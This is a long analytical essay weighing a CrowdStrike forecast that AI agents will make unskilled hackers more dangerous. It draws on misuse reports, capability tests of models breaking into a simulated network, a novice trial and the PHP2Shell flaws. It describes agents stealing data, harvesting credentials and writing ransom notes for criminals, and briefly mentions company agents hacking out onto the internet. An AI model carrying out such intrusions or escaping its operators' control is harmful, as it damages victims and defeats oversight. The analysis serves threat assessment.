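Money is hardly a barrier for tasks that a cheap model can do. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. VAPOR PANDA's 1.4 billion tokens of planning would cost about $17 at the average rate in the institute's V4-Pro estimate, and about $1,200 at the Opus rate. The group ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, so the true cost may have been closer to the lower figure, although its mix of new and repeated text could change the price a good deal.

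How much an attacker can do with a token budget depends on which model the tokens come from. The groups in the October report mostly used older models, perhaps to save money, which is some evidence that price holds attackers back. But any savings came as much from using less capable models as from using fewer tokens. CrowdStrike is probably right that a lack of engineering talent no longer stops people from attacking many weak targets. Its claim that token budget is the *primary* remaining barrier is much less certain, and it is probably wrong for hard targets.

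### How much hacking would $1,000 buy?

The best public figure for the cost of a difficult intrusion comes from the test that Constantin reports. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168, or about six runs for $1,000.

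A budget of $1,000 may soon buy many more runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If the cost of breaking into the simulated network fell at that rate, a run would cost about $13 in December 2027, and $1,000 would buy about 77.

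The 13-fold figure is an average of quite different rates. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on puzzles based on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. After a year, $1,000 would buy 28 runs at the slow rate and almost 450 at the fast one, though the fast rate is unlikely to last all year. Models first solved this network only recently, so the true number could still be well above 77.

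The five benchmarks behind the estimate cover maths, science and games of skill, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), and none of them tests hacking. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market. The institute's results allow one direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra's median cost on the same network was $429, so the newer model was about 60 per cent cheaper. That fits with rapidly falling prices, but two models from one company are too few to establish a yearly rate.

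Breaking into a real company would also cost more than $168. OpenAI's safeguards were off in the test, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attacker would have to find a suitable organisation and get in, pay for failed attempts and perhaps start again after being thrown out, all of which would raise the price. The six runs would also all be on one network that the model can beat every time, while six different companies would not all be equally easy.

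Attacking many real organisations would probably cost less than $168. The institute spent five months building and securing its network, and even there the quickest run cost about $50. The groups in the October report attacked systems with ordinary, preventable weaknesses, for which cheaper models may be enough. An attacker with stolen access to a model pays nothing for the tokens.

The estimate for next year is also limited because Epoch AI measures the price of a fixed score. A benchmark's questions stay the same, but companies fix flaws, replace old systems and can use the same cheaper models to look for their own weaknesses. If they do, an attacker in late 2027 will need better performance than today's to get into the same company, and the price of that performance will have fallen by less. A run against an organisation that has changed nothing might cost a few dollars or less, and a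 novice would need time more than money, to choose victims and make use of whatever the agent obtains.

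## Do other investigators and tests find the same?

Other companies have also caught people using AI to attack dozens or hundreds of organisations, and at least one of those attackers had little skill. The companies disagree about how far AI makes up for missing skill. Anthropic thinks AI has made lone attackers as capable as state hackers, while researchers at Cisco found that skilled people still benefit far more from it. The best trial with novices used models from 2025, and most of its results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

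### More than 600 firewalls

The best-documented attacker with limited skill was active months before the groups in CrowdStrike's October report. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes how the attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon's investigators believe the attacker was a Russian-speaking person or small group after money, with low to medium skill.

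This rating deserves more trust than most because Amazon could see what the attacker had tried and failed to do. Like CrowdStrike's four groups, the attacker had left working files on an open server, including attack plans written by AI, their own notes and the source code for their tools.

The attacker looked for firewall login pages exposed to the internet and tried common passwords on them, using at least two commercial AI services to write the tools and plan the attacks. At several organisations, the attacker moved from the firewall into the internal network, copied the complete store of staff logins and targeted the backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before they lock a victim's files. Novices with a bought login tend to get stuck well before this point, so AI probably let the attacker do some things they could not have done alone.

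AWS says the attacker still "largely failed" at anything beyond the most straightforward attacks. The notes record repeated failures, and the attacker concluded that one victim's important systems were well protected. When a network differed from the plan, the attacker could not adapt it or repair a broken tool, and moved on to an easier target.

An agent could have done some of that adapting. According to Amazon, AI mostly wrote plans and tools, and a person who only half understood them had to make them work. With a good agent, the same person might get further in 2027 without having learned anything. But some attacks failed because the victim had already fixed the flaw or closed the connection the attack needed, and an agent would have had to find another way in. The case therefore supports the forecast mainly for organisations with weak defences.

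### Lone attackers with full agents

Agents were making decisions during intrusions more than a year before CrowdStrike's warning. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them. The criminal let Claude choose which data to take, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Claude also studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. An agent can evidently help turn stolen data into money, although getting a victim to pay a ransom is harder than setting the amount.

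A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a more ambitious lone attacker, whose campaign the company disrupted. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a website where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access to Claude, so the hacktivist paid nothing for tokens.

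Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into the equals of state groups, but it is hard to tell how much skill this hacktivist started with. They ran a system of several agents and a purpose-built tool for finding stolen access. They also broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, using an attack that Claude helped develop. The case would support the forecast only if Claude supplied most of the ability, and the hacktivist may already have been a capable programmer.

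### Does skill still matter?

Anthropic says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It has unusually good evidence about who did what, because it can see what attackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did. CrowdStrike gets such records only when an attacker leaves a server open. But Anthropic sees only people who use Claude, and it is investigating the misuse of a product it sells.

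Several of the attackers in the September report were not beginners. One was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established state group. Others were probably affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts. A third operation included two Chinese computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, and its agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network devices in one month.

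The students are more relevant to CrowdStrike's forecast than the spies are. Two undergraduates would not normally run an exploit laboratory, but they had more training than CrowdStrike's "low-skilled hackers" presumably have. They resemble the attacker who targeted the South Korean banks, who also seems to have had some training and may have gained more from agents than a complete beginner would.

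The ShinyHunters cases are better evidence of what attackers no longer need to know. The operators often gave an agent a general goal, such as finding valuable data with a stolen login, and left the details to it. Anthropic thinks the operators frequently did not understand the networks they were in. In one break-in, an operator went from a single stolen access token (a digital pass, not the kind of token AI companies bill for) to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of such passes, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

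With an agent, these operators did not need to understand an unfamiliar network, which has long been the hardest thing for novices to learn. They still relied on other skills of their own. One had searched 1.8 million Android apps for login details that developers had left inside by mistake, and the collective already knew how to extort companies.

Anthropic also says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable ones. They can show what some attackers achieve with agents, but not how often low-skilled attackers succeed. One lone hacktivist got into 14 organisations, but many others may have tried and failed. Even in these cases, people still picked the targets, looked through what the agents had stolen and arranged to profit from it. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. CyberScoop's summary of the report, that AI has removed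 state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, therefore overstates what the cases show.

Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, came to a more cautious view a month earlier. Programs such as Claude Code and Cursor record what their users type, and Talos collected these records from attackers' computers. The records cover models from several companies, so they give a broader picture than Anthropic's data. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that what attackers could do with AI depended largely on the skill they already had. Novices produced malware that technically worked but did little, and they could not improve it, while advanced users built complex and impressive tools with the same kinds of models.

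Talos and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic compares attackers today with those of a year ago and finds that one person can now do what used to take a team. Talos compares skilled and unskilled people when both use AI and finds a wide gap between them. Both could be right if everyone has improved but experts have improved most. Talos's results are still a reason to doubt that novices will become "a lot" more dangerous.

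The novices in Talos's records may also have been using AI for a task where it is a poor substitute for skill. Many of the attackers Talos studied wanted it to write software. Someone who can't program has trouble noticing that malware is bad, and so can't ask for the right changes. An agent inside a network gets clearer feedback. If this explains the difference, unskilled attackers will do better as they move from asking AI for tools to letting agents carry out the attack.

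Palo Alto Networks' findings do little to settle whether agentic AI makes low-skilled hackers more dangerous. Dekel and Fakterman list lateral movement and login theft among their topics, so the agents they tracked seem to have got past the first machine in at least some cases. But it is hard to judge the attackers' skill from the standard tools they used, because experts use them too.

The investigators agree much more closely about how the attacks succeed. The attacker Amazon investigated relied on weak passwords. Anthropic lists mostly stolen logins, unpatched devices, exposed services and fraudulent emails, though the hacktivist's undocumented flaw is a partial exception. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike had also described ordinary security problems that the victims could have prevented. All these companies sell security products or AI and benefit when the threat seems urgent, so Amazon's and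 Talos's findings that unskilled attackers often did badly are more convincing.

### What the British network test measured

Tests can measure how much of an attack a model can carry out without help, which investigations cannot. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardened network, in all 12 runs. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra did the same in all 11 runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

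A model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20, so a perfect score doesn't mean that a model always succeeds. But the difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute (AISI) built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the network's protections, including a separate computer for administrators, encrypted internal traffic and security software on each machine. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their only goal was to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems, and the institute gave them no advice on how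 to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours.

Some conditions made this easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off and no security team was watching, though the machines did run security software. The setup error, a mistake in a router, let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. One of Windows' built-in protections was also off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the updates released since September 2026.

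Other differences could make real companies easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy, which is small, has no real users and doesn't depend on cloud services the way most companies now do. A real company would have staff for an attacker to deceive and probably some neglected old systems to exploit. It would also have parts that the test doesn't represent, so success on Zero Energy can't be converted into a success rate against real companies.

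The router mistake seriously weakens the test as a measure of the model, because it removed part of the task. It matters somewhat less for the forecast about novices, because a novice who buys a login skips much the same part of an intrusion. The models showed they could continue from there, which such a novice can't do alone.

Even so, the institute measured what the models can do unaided, not what a novice could do with them. As in the earlier tests, experts set up the task and wrote a precise goal, with a clear way to tell whether the models had reached it. A novice's goal would be vaguer, such as making money. The institute thinks a person steering the agent could improve its results. A skilled person probably would, but a novice might just as easily make them worse by interrupting an agent that was on the right track.

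The result still matters for unskilled attackers, because if a novice had the institute's setup, they might do nearly as well on this network as an expert who typed the same goal and left the agent alone. If so, the forecast depends largely on whether novices can get an equally capable model that will do what they ask.

Novices might get a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra from those that anyone can download. In the AI Security Institute's internal tests in 2025, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and the gap has narrowed since. With the same delay, a downloadable model would match Astra between about May and September 2027, just within CrowdStrike's twelve-month forecast. However, the institute warns that its results do not predict whether downloadable models will reproduce the most recent jumps in ability. If Astra's jump takes twice as long to reproduce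 as earlier ones, most novices will not have such a model until after the forecast period ends.

Irregular, a second tester, also found a sharp improvement when models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol managed between 14 and 17 per cent at each level. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the next level up. These tests use real products, so the improvement is not limited to the institute's simulated network. Like the institute's tests, they do not include novices.

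### Trials with novices

To find out how much AI helps novices, researchers have to compare novices who have AI with similar novices who don't. The AI Security Institute commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers recruited 157 people with different levels of skill and gave half of them access to AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a whole attack.

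AI raised the share of novices who finished the easiest chain by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, while technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant, meaning they could plausibly be due to chance. AI may still have helped. Suppose 20 of 40 novices with AI finished a chain, compared with 13 of 40 without it. The difference is about 18 percentage points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 21 points in either direction, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost 40 points. A trial of this size can miss an effect that would matter a great deal if thousands of criminals had the same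 tools.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue. A good tutorial does much the same. There was less evidence that AI helped novices throughout an attack. CrowdStrike's forecast depends on such help if it means more than an increase in simple attacks.

The trial may understate how much AI helps a determined criminal. The AI refused requests from half the participants who used it, which made them less efficient, and criminals can spend weeks on an attack. The trial may also overstate how much AI helps novices who already have the kits sold on criminal markets.

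A bigger problem is that RAND's participants used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Even the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. RAND's trial therefore cannot show how the same novices would have done with GPT-6 Astra.

RAND seems to have changed its view within about a month of publishing its trial, because newer AI was quickly making the results out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) compared the performance of AI agents with that of people. The researchers concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes hacking abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. But they did not test novices using the agents.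 They inferred the claim in the title from what agents can do, which, like the inference from Zero Energy, assumes that a novice can get hold of a capable agent and will not hinder it.

A hacking competition gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Hack The Box, which runs a training platform for hackers, held a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one challenge. The teams with agents solved significantly more. However, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the benefit went mainly to experienced teams and that less-skilled teams had weaker results.

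This is almost the opposite of RAND's pattern, in which novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. The difference in tasks may explain this. RAND's novices gained on an easy chain, mostly at the start, where a little guidance helps a lot. On harder challenges, an inexperienced team may spend hours following an agent's wrong approach. But the contest teams chose whether to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the others in other ways. Some groups must also be quite small once the 120 teams are divided by skill. I would put more weight on RAND's random assignment than on the number of teams in the contest, though neither study settles who gains most.

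The closest study of a beginner using an agent involves only one person. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used Cybersecurity AI, a penetration-testing harness, on challenges from a national competition. The student could try many strategies and spent little time on each, which fits the idea that agents make trial and error quick. The study also raised problems of trust and dependence. Because it had no second student working without the agent, it cannot show how much difference the agent made.

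There appears to be no published trial in which researchers randomly gave some novices agents that run on the strongest models of 2026. Such a trial would be the most direct test of CrowdStrike's claim. It would need only a few hundred beginners, a comparison group with ordinary hacking kits, and a network like The Last Ones rather than a realistic company network.

### Have unskilled attackers become more dangerous over time?

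CrowdStrike predicts a change over time, which even a perfect trial could only partly test. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to measuring real attackers in the same way at two different times. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute to the harm, and the actual or possible damage.

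The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues also saw more attackers of low or medium skill use Claude during live attacks, not only to prepare for them. Requests to write malware and other tools fell by 12 per cent, while requests to look for user accounts inside a network rose by about 9 per cent.

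This is the best available evidence that unskilled attackers are becoming more dangerous, but the comparison has a major weakness because Anthropic can only ban the attackers it detects. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. That part could be large. For example, if 33 of 100 banned accounts are serious, and Anthropic then becomes twice as good at catching serious attackers but no better at catching the rest, it will ban 66 serious accounts and 67 others. The serious share would rise from 33 to about 50 per cent even though the attackers had not changed.

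Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Attackers who use agents leave long records of their work, so the sample may over-represent them.

In their data, an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other parts of the score. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had made skill less important, but also if the skill ratings were unreliable. They may well be, because Claude assigned them from the attackers' requests and use of tools.

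The same data show that the change is recent. Up to March 2026, 80 per cent of the 832 attackers Anthropic studied had used Claude Code, but only 54 of them, or 6.5 per cent, had used AI for lateral movement, the part of an intrusion that defeats most novices. Most wanted help with preparation, such as writing malware or hiding it from security software.

CrowdStrike's four groups began their attacks in May, two months after these data end, and the models that beat Zero Energy came later still. A second year of the same analysis, with separate results for low-skilled accounts, would test the forecast much better than another list of notable cases. Anthropic would also have to apply its current detection methods to the older records to rule out better detection as the explanation.

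## What still holds unskilled attackers back?

An unskilled attacker with an excellent agent still has to find weakly defended victims, keep access to a model, profit from the break-in and avoid arrest. If these problems limit unskilled attackers more than their lack of hacking skill does, agents could improve a great deal by October 2027 without making these attackers much more dangerous. On the day CrowdStrike published its report, two serious flaws became public in software that runs most of the world's websites, which began an early test of how fast attackers can use AI.

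### Familiar security controls

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, September 2026) reports the views of four experts who think familiar controls and policy can largely contain hacking by AI. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade is vice president of threat intelligence at SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike. Matt Hartman was a senior official at CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, and is now at the technology company Merlin Group. Ciaran Martin used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Matt Tait worked on information security at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

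The four were responding to a different fear from CrowdStrike's. Over the summer, AI companies' own agents had hacked their way onto the open internet, and some people concluded that AI might soon take it over. Guerrero-Saade concedes that the incidents deserve serious attention but objects to using them to argue that AI will kill everyone. Hartman says companies can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and watch for odd behaviour, though this will make the agents somewhat slower and less capable.

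Hartman's advice is of limited use against criminals, because whoever runs the agent sets most of these controls, and criminals have no reason to restrict their own agents. An AI company can still monitor how customers use its model, but not once someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

Martin's argument applies more directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of taking over the entire internet. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. CrowdStrike's forecast has more support on how agents would break in, since investigators have seen them get in through weak passwords and unpatched systems. But law enforcement is a bigger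 obstacle for a low-skilled hacker, who can be arrested, than for a runaway agent.

The best evidence that ordinary controls stop unskilled attackers comes from early 2026, when one broke into more than 600 firewalls but then failed against victims that had fixed the relevant flaws. CrowdStrike's four groups also relied on preventable weaknesses. A sceptic can fairly say that agents are just finding systems that were already neglected.

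Attackers still have many poorly defended systems left to find. If novices working by hand have reached only a small share of them, agents could multiply the number of victims without breaching any well-defended system. CrowdStrike's forecast would then come true even though security controls still worked.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but that the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, built working exploits and told the maintainers.

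PHP2Shell looked like an ideal opportunity for attackers with AI. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that details leaked the day before the fixes came out and that the first attempts at exploitation dated from 17 October. On the day of the fixes, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quoted researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, who wrote that the impact "cannot be overstated". By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, and banks in Japan had gone offline.

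Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none of the attempts had worked. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The operators of Mirai, a type of botnet, joined the attacks, but on 23 October Kovacs still knew of no confirmed success (2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*).

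The clearest explanation comes from CrowdSec, a security company whose software blocked many of these attempts. Its *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) attributes the lack of mass break-ins to the absence of a public exploit that worked reliably on a normal PHP installation. GitHub had hundreds of supposed exploits, but very few were genuine. Of the 1,187 internet addresses CrowdSec saw sending attack requests over five days, half sent only one, although the known techniques need several requests to the same server. Only 24 sent ten or more to the same CrowdSec sensor.

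These figures suggest that many people downloaded a tool, tried it and gave up. The figures may exaggerate how quickly attackers lost interest, because CrowdSec's software blocked every request and blocked attackers may have gone elsewhere. By contrast, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports about 209,000 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October. That averages roughly 500 per address, though a few addresses could account for most of them. GreyNoise recorded the attempts on sensors, some of them deliberately vulnerable, and confirmed two successes, both from one address.

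SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that alarm over the PHP2Shell flaws had faded by 26 October. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking them to an attack on a European government agency. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on a decoy server configured to make them easy. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said the whole industry had spent almost a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell" without any sign of reliable, indiscriminate attacks.

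Knott's remark counts against CrowdStrike's claim that the token budget is the main barrier, since the crowd had plenty of tokens but still no working exploit. Experts at the security company Trail of Bits had built one that its chief executive called "production-grade", meaning that it worked against standard configurations under normal load. The company chose not to release it, which partly explains why the crowd was held back.

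### An attack that did work

The alarm was fading on 26 October, but a serious attack had taken place the day before. A suspected China-linked attacker had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw and taken full control of 25 servers running one vendor's firewall software. Three belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*, instead counts two government-affiliated servers, and Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, gives a total of 24 firewalls.

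The Israeli security company Dream, which discovered the attack, found Claude Code on the attacker's machines. It also found an AI hacking platform set up to use DeepSeek's models and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi models. The style of nearly 40 scripts suggested AI had helped write them. The attacker had developed a private exploit for this one firewall in a lab, then narrowed a list of about 19,000 devices to 240 and got into roughly a tenth of those.

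Attackers with AI exploited the flaws within four days of the fixes, much as people had feared. But the choice of targets and the lab work suggest an experienced team, and Dream's evidence doesn't show how much of the exploit itself came from AI.

No wave of break-ins seems to have followed. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that mass website hacks had been "largely averted". Almost a month later, a new flaw reopened the same route into PHP (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction, which would be a strange question if attackers had broken into huge numbers of websites.

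Defenders deserve some of the credit. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes how the flaws set off a worldwide rush to install the fixes. CrowdSec had a filter against the attack running almost four hours before PHP released those fixes. Because Calif used AI, the maintainers also learned of working exploits before the public did. This supports the sceptics' point that defenders have the same models, but a fix protects only those who install it, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the flaws became public.

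### Why PHP2Shell is weak evidence about novices

The episode shows that attackers in general could not turn a famous flaw into mass break-ins within days, even with the AI of October 2026. Nobody knows how many of the people behind those requests were unskilled, or how many used agents, so we can't conclude that unskilled attackers with agents tried and failed. In the busiest phase of CrowdSec's data, 405 addresses appeared in five hours, and CrowdSec thinks they were mainly one existing fleet of machines switching targets. A single competent operator could have controlled that fleet.

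PHP2Shell was also an unusually hard test. One of the two flaws involves corrupting a server's memory, and an exploit that works on one configuration may fail on another. The two less skilled groups CrowdStrike described broke into government systems without using this kind of exploit.

Attackers start exploiting easier flaws much sooner. In July 2026 researchers disclosed wp2shell, a way into WordPress, the website software. According to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026), exploit tools appeared on GitHub within hours and scanning began at once. Elastic soon saw matching traces on its customers' machines. For flaws with a demonstration exploit, CrowdStrike reported that 88 per cent of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of release. This figure leaves out flaws that no attacker managed to exploit.

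These cases suggest that unskilled attackers depend heavily on someone else publishing a working tool, as they did long before AI. An agent that could write a reliable exploit by itself would end this dependence. October's failures don't show whether the best agents could already do so, because most of the attackers CrowdStrike studied used older models and OpenAI didn't launch GPT-6.2 Astra until November.

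### Mistakes the operator can't see

PHP2Shell also showed how hard it can be to tell whether an attack has worked. Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that Karimi, announcing the successes on the decoy server, stressed that this was more than "a crash followed by a suspicious process". Professionals had been arguing for days over evidence that turned out to be ambiguous, and Palo Alto Networks got one case wrong. A novice whose agent reports a successful break-in is far less able to judge whether it happened. The novice could also waste a week and a good deal of money on one of the fake exploits on GitHub.

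The best reply is that most steps in an intrusion give clearer feedback than this, and that an attacker with hundreds of targets can tolerate being misled about some of them. For harder steps, the harness could have a second agent test the first one's reports, but two copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

### Traces and exposure

Unskilled attackers are often easy to spot. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes an attack tool that put its own name in the requests it sent, so a defender could have blocked it by searching for that name. The earliest related activity that GreyNoise saw also came from a scanner that identified itself. The people running these tools either didn't know they were so easy to identify or didn't care. All four groups in CrowdStrike's report made a worse mistake and left their servers open.

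Exposure doesn't necessarily stop an attacker, though. By the time CrowdStrike found the infrastructure used against the South Korean banks, the attacker had already taken the data. CrowdStrike could not confirm the attacker's identity even with their probable résumé. Investigators are also more likely to find careless attackers, so the known cases probably make attackers in general look clumsier than they are.

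The sceptics' argument is stronger over a longer period. A novice who attacks 200 organisations leaves traces at each one, and one of those traces may eventually lead to an arrest. But an investigation can easily take more than a year, and the forecast covers only twelve months.

### Getting paid

A copied database is worth nothing to a thief who can't sell it. The person who attacked the South Korean banks had to ask Claude where hackers usually trade such data, while the ShinyHunters members who used agents belonged to a group that already knew how to extort companies. Many newcomers who can break in but can't find a buyer will presumably lose interest.

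AI can help with some of this. One criminal, for example, had Claude set the ransom demands. But a model can't give a novice a reputation among other criminals, and there is no good evidence on how often novices who use agents get paid.

Attacks can harm people even when the attacker makes no money. At Shinhan Bank, 25,000 customers lost control of their personal information, whether or not anyone bought it. The French-speaking hacktivist who published the names of a political movement's supporters wasn't looking for a buyer. The difficulty of making money should limit how many unskilled criminals carry on for years, but it does little to protect the people they attack before giving up.

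### Losing access to a model

AI companies can cut off attackers who use their models, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts it studied. Tait argues that Anthropic's best models can't escape and run in the wild because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". If so, a criminal couldn't run one at home either. They would need an account with a company that runs it, and the company could close that account.

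Criminals can use other people's accounts, as in the LLMjacking that CrowdStrike documented and the hacktivist's stolen access to Claude. Closing accounts works less well when attackers have several suppliers. The attacker who exploited PHP2Shell had tools from one American and two Chinese developers, so losing any one of them would probably have hindered the operation without ending it.

Attackers banned from the best models can switch to downloadable ones, which nobody can take back. AI companies' bans therefore mostly delay attackers, for roughly as long as downloadable models take to catch up.

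### Will better models remove these obstacles within a year?

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about the forecast, depending on whether they think the remaining obstacles are weaknesses in the models. If they are, better and cheaper models could remove many of them by October 2027. Sceptics can answer that attackers with better models would still face victims who have installed security updates, need to find trustworthy buyers and risk arrest.

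The technical obstacles look the most temporary. Experts had reliable PHP2Shell exploits in October, and newer models are much better at finding and exploiting flaws than the summer's models were. If downloadable models catch up at their usual pace, novices could have one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra before the twelve months are out, and they wouldn't need an account that a provider could ban. A better model should also make fewer mistakes that its operator has to catch.

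The other obstacles will probably still be there in a year, but they didn't prevent the attacks of 2026. The Indonesian-speaking group broke into government systems despite the same police and security advice. These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that novices will soon defeat well-defended organisations and grow rich from it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will hit more of the badly defended ones.

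The next flaw like PHP2Shell would help settle the disagreement. In October 2026, most attackers failed without a working exploit that someone else had published. If unskilled attackers break into thousands of servers through a similar flaw in 2027 before anyone publishes an exploit for it, better models will have removed the main obstacle attackers faced with PHP2Shell.

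## How far can CrowdStrike's figures and forecast be trusted?

CrowdStrike's published accounts of particular attacks have held up fairly well. Its headline statistics are much weaker support for the forecast, because each counts something different and none separates low-skilled attackers from the rest.

### The 89 per cent rise

In February 2026, CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* described an "89% increase in the number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. An adversary here is a group of attackers, so as worded, the figure covers all attacks by those groups, whether or not they used AI in a given attack. If a ransomware gang once had a chatbot translate an email, all of the gang's attacks could be counted.

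Where CrowdStrike presents the figure, it doesn't say how much a group must use AI to be called "AI-enabled" or how many attacks it counted. An 89 per cent increase could be a rise from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

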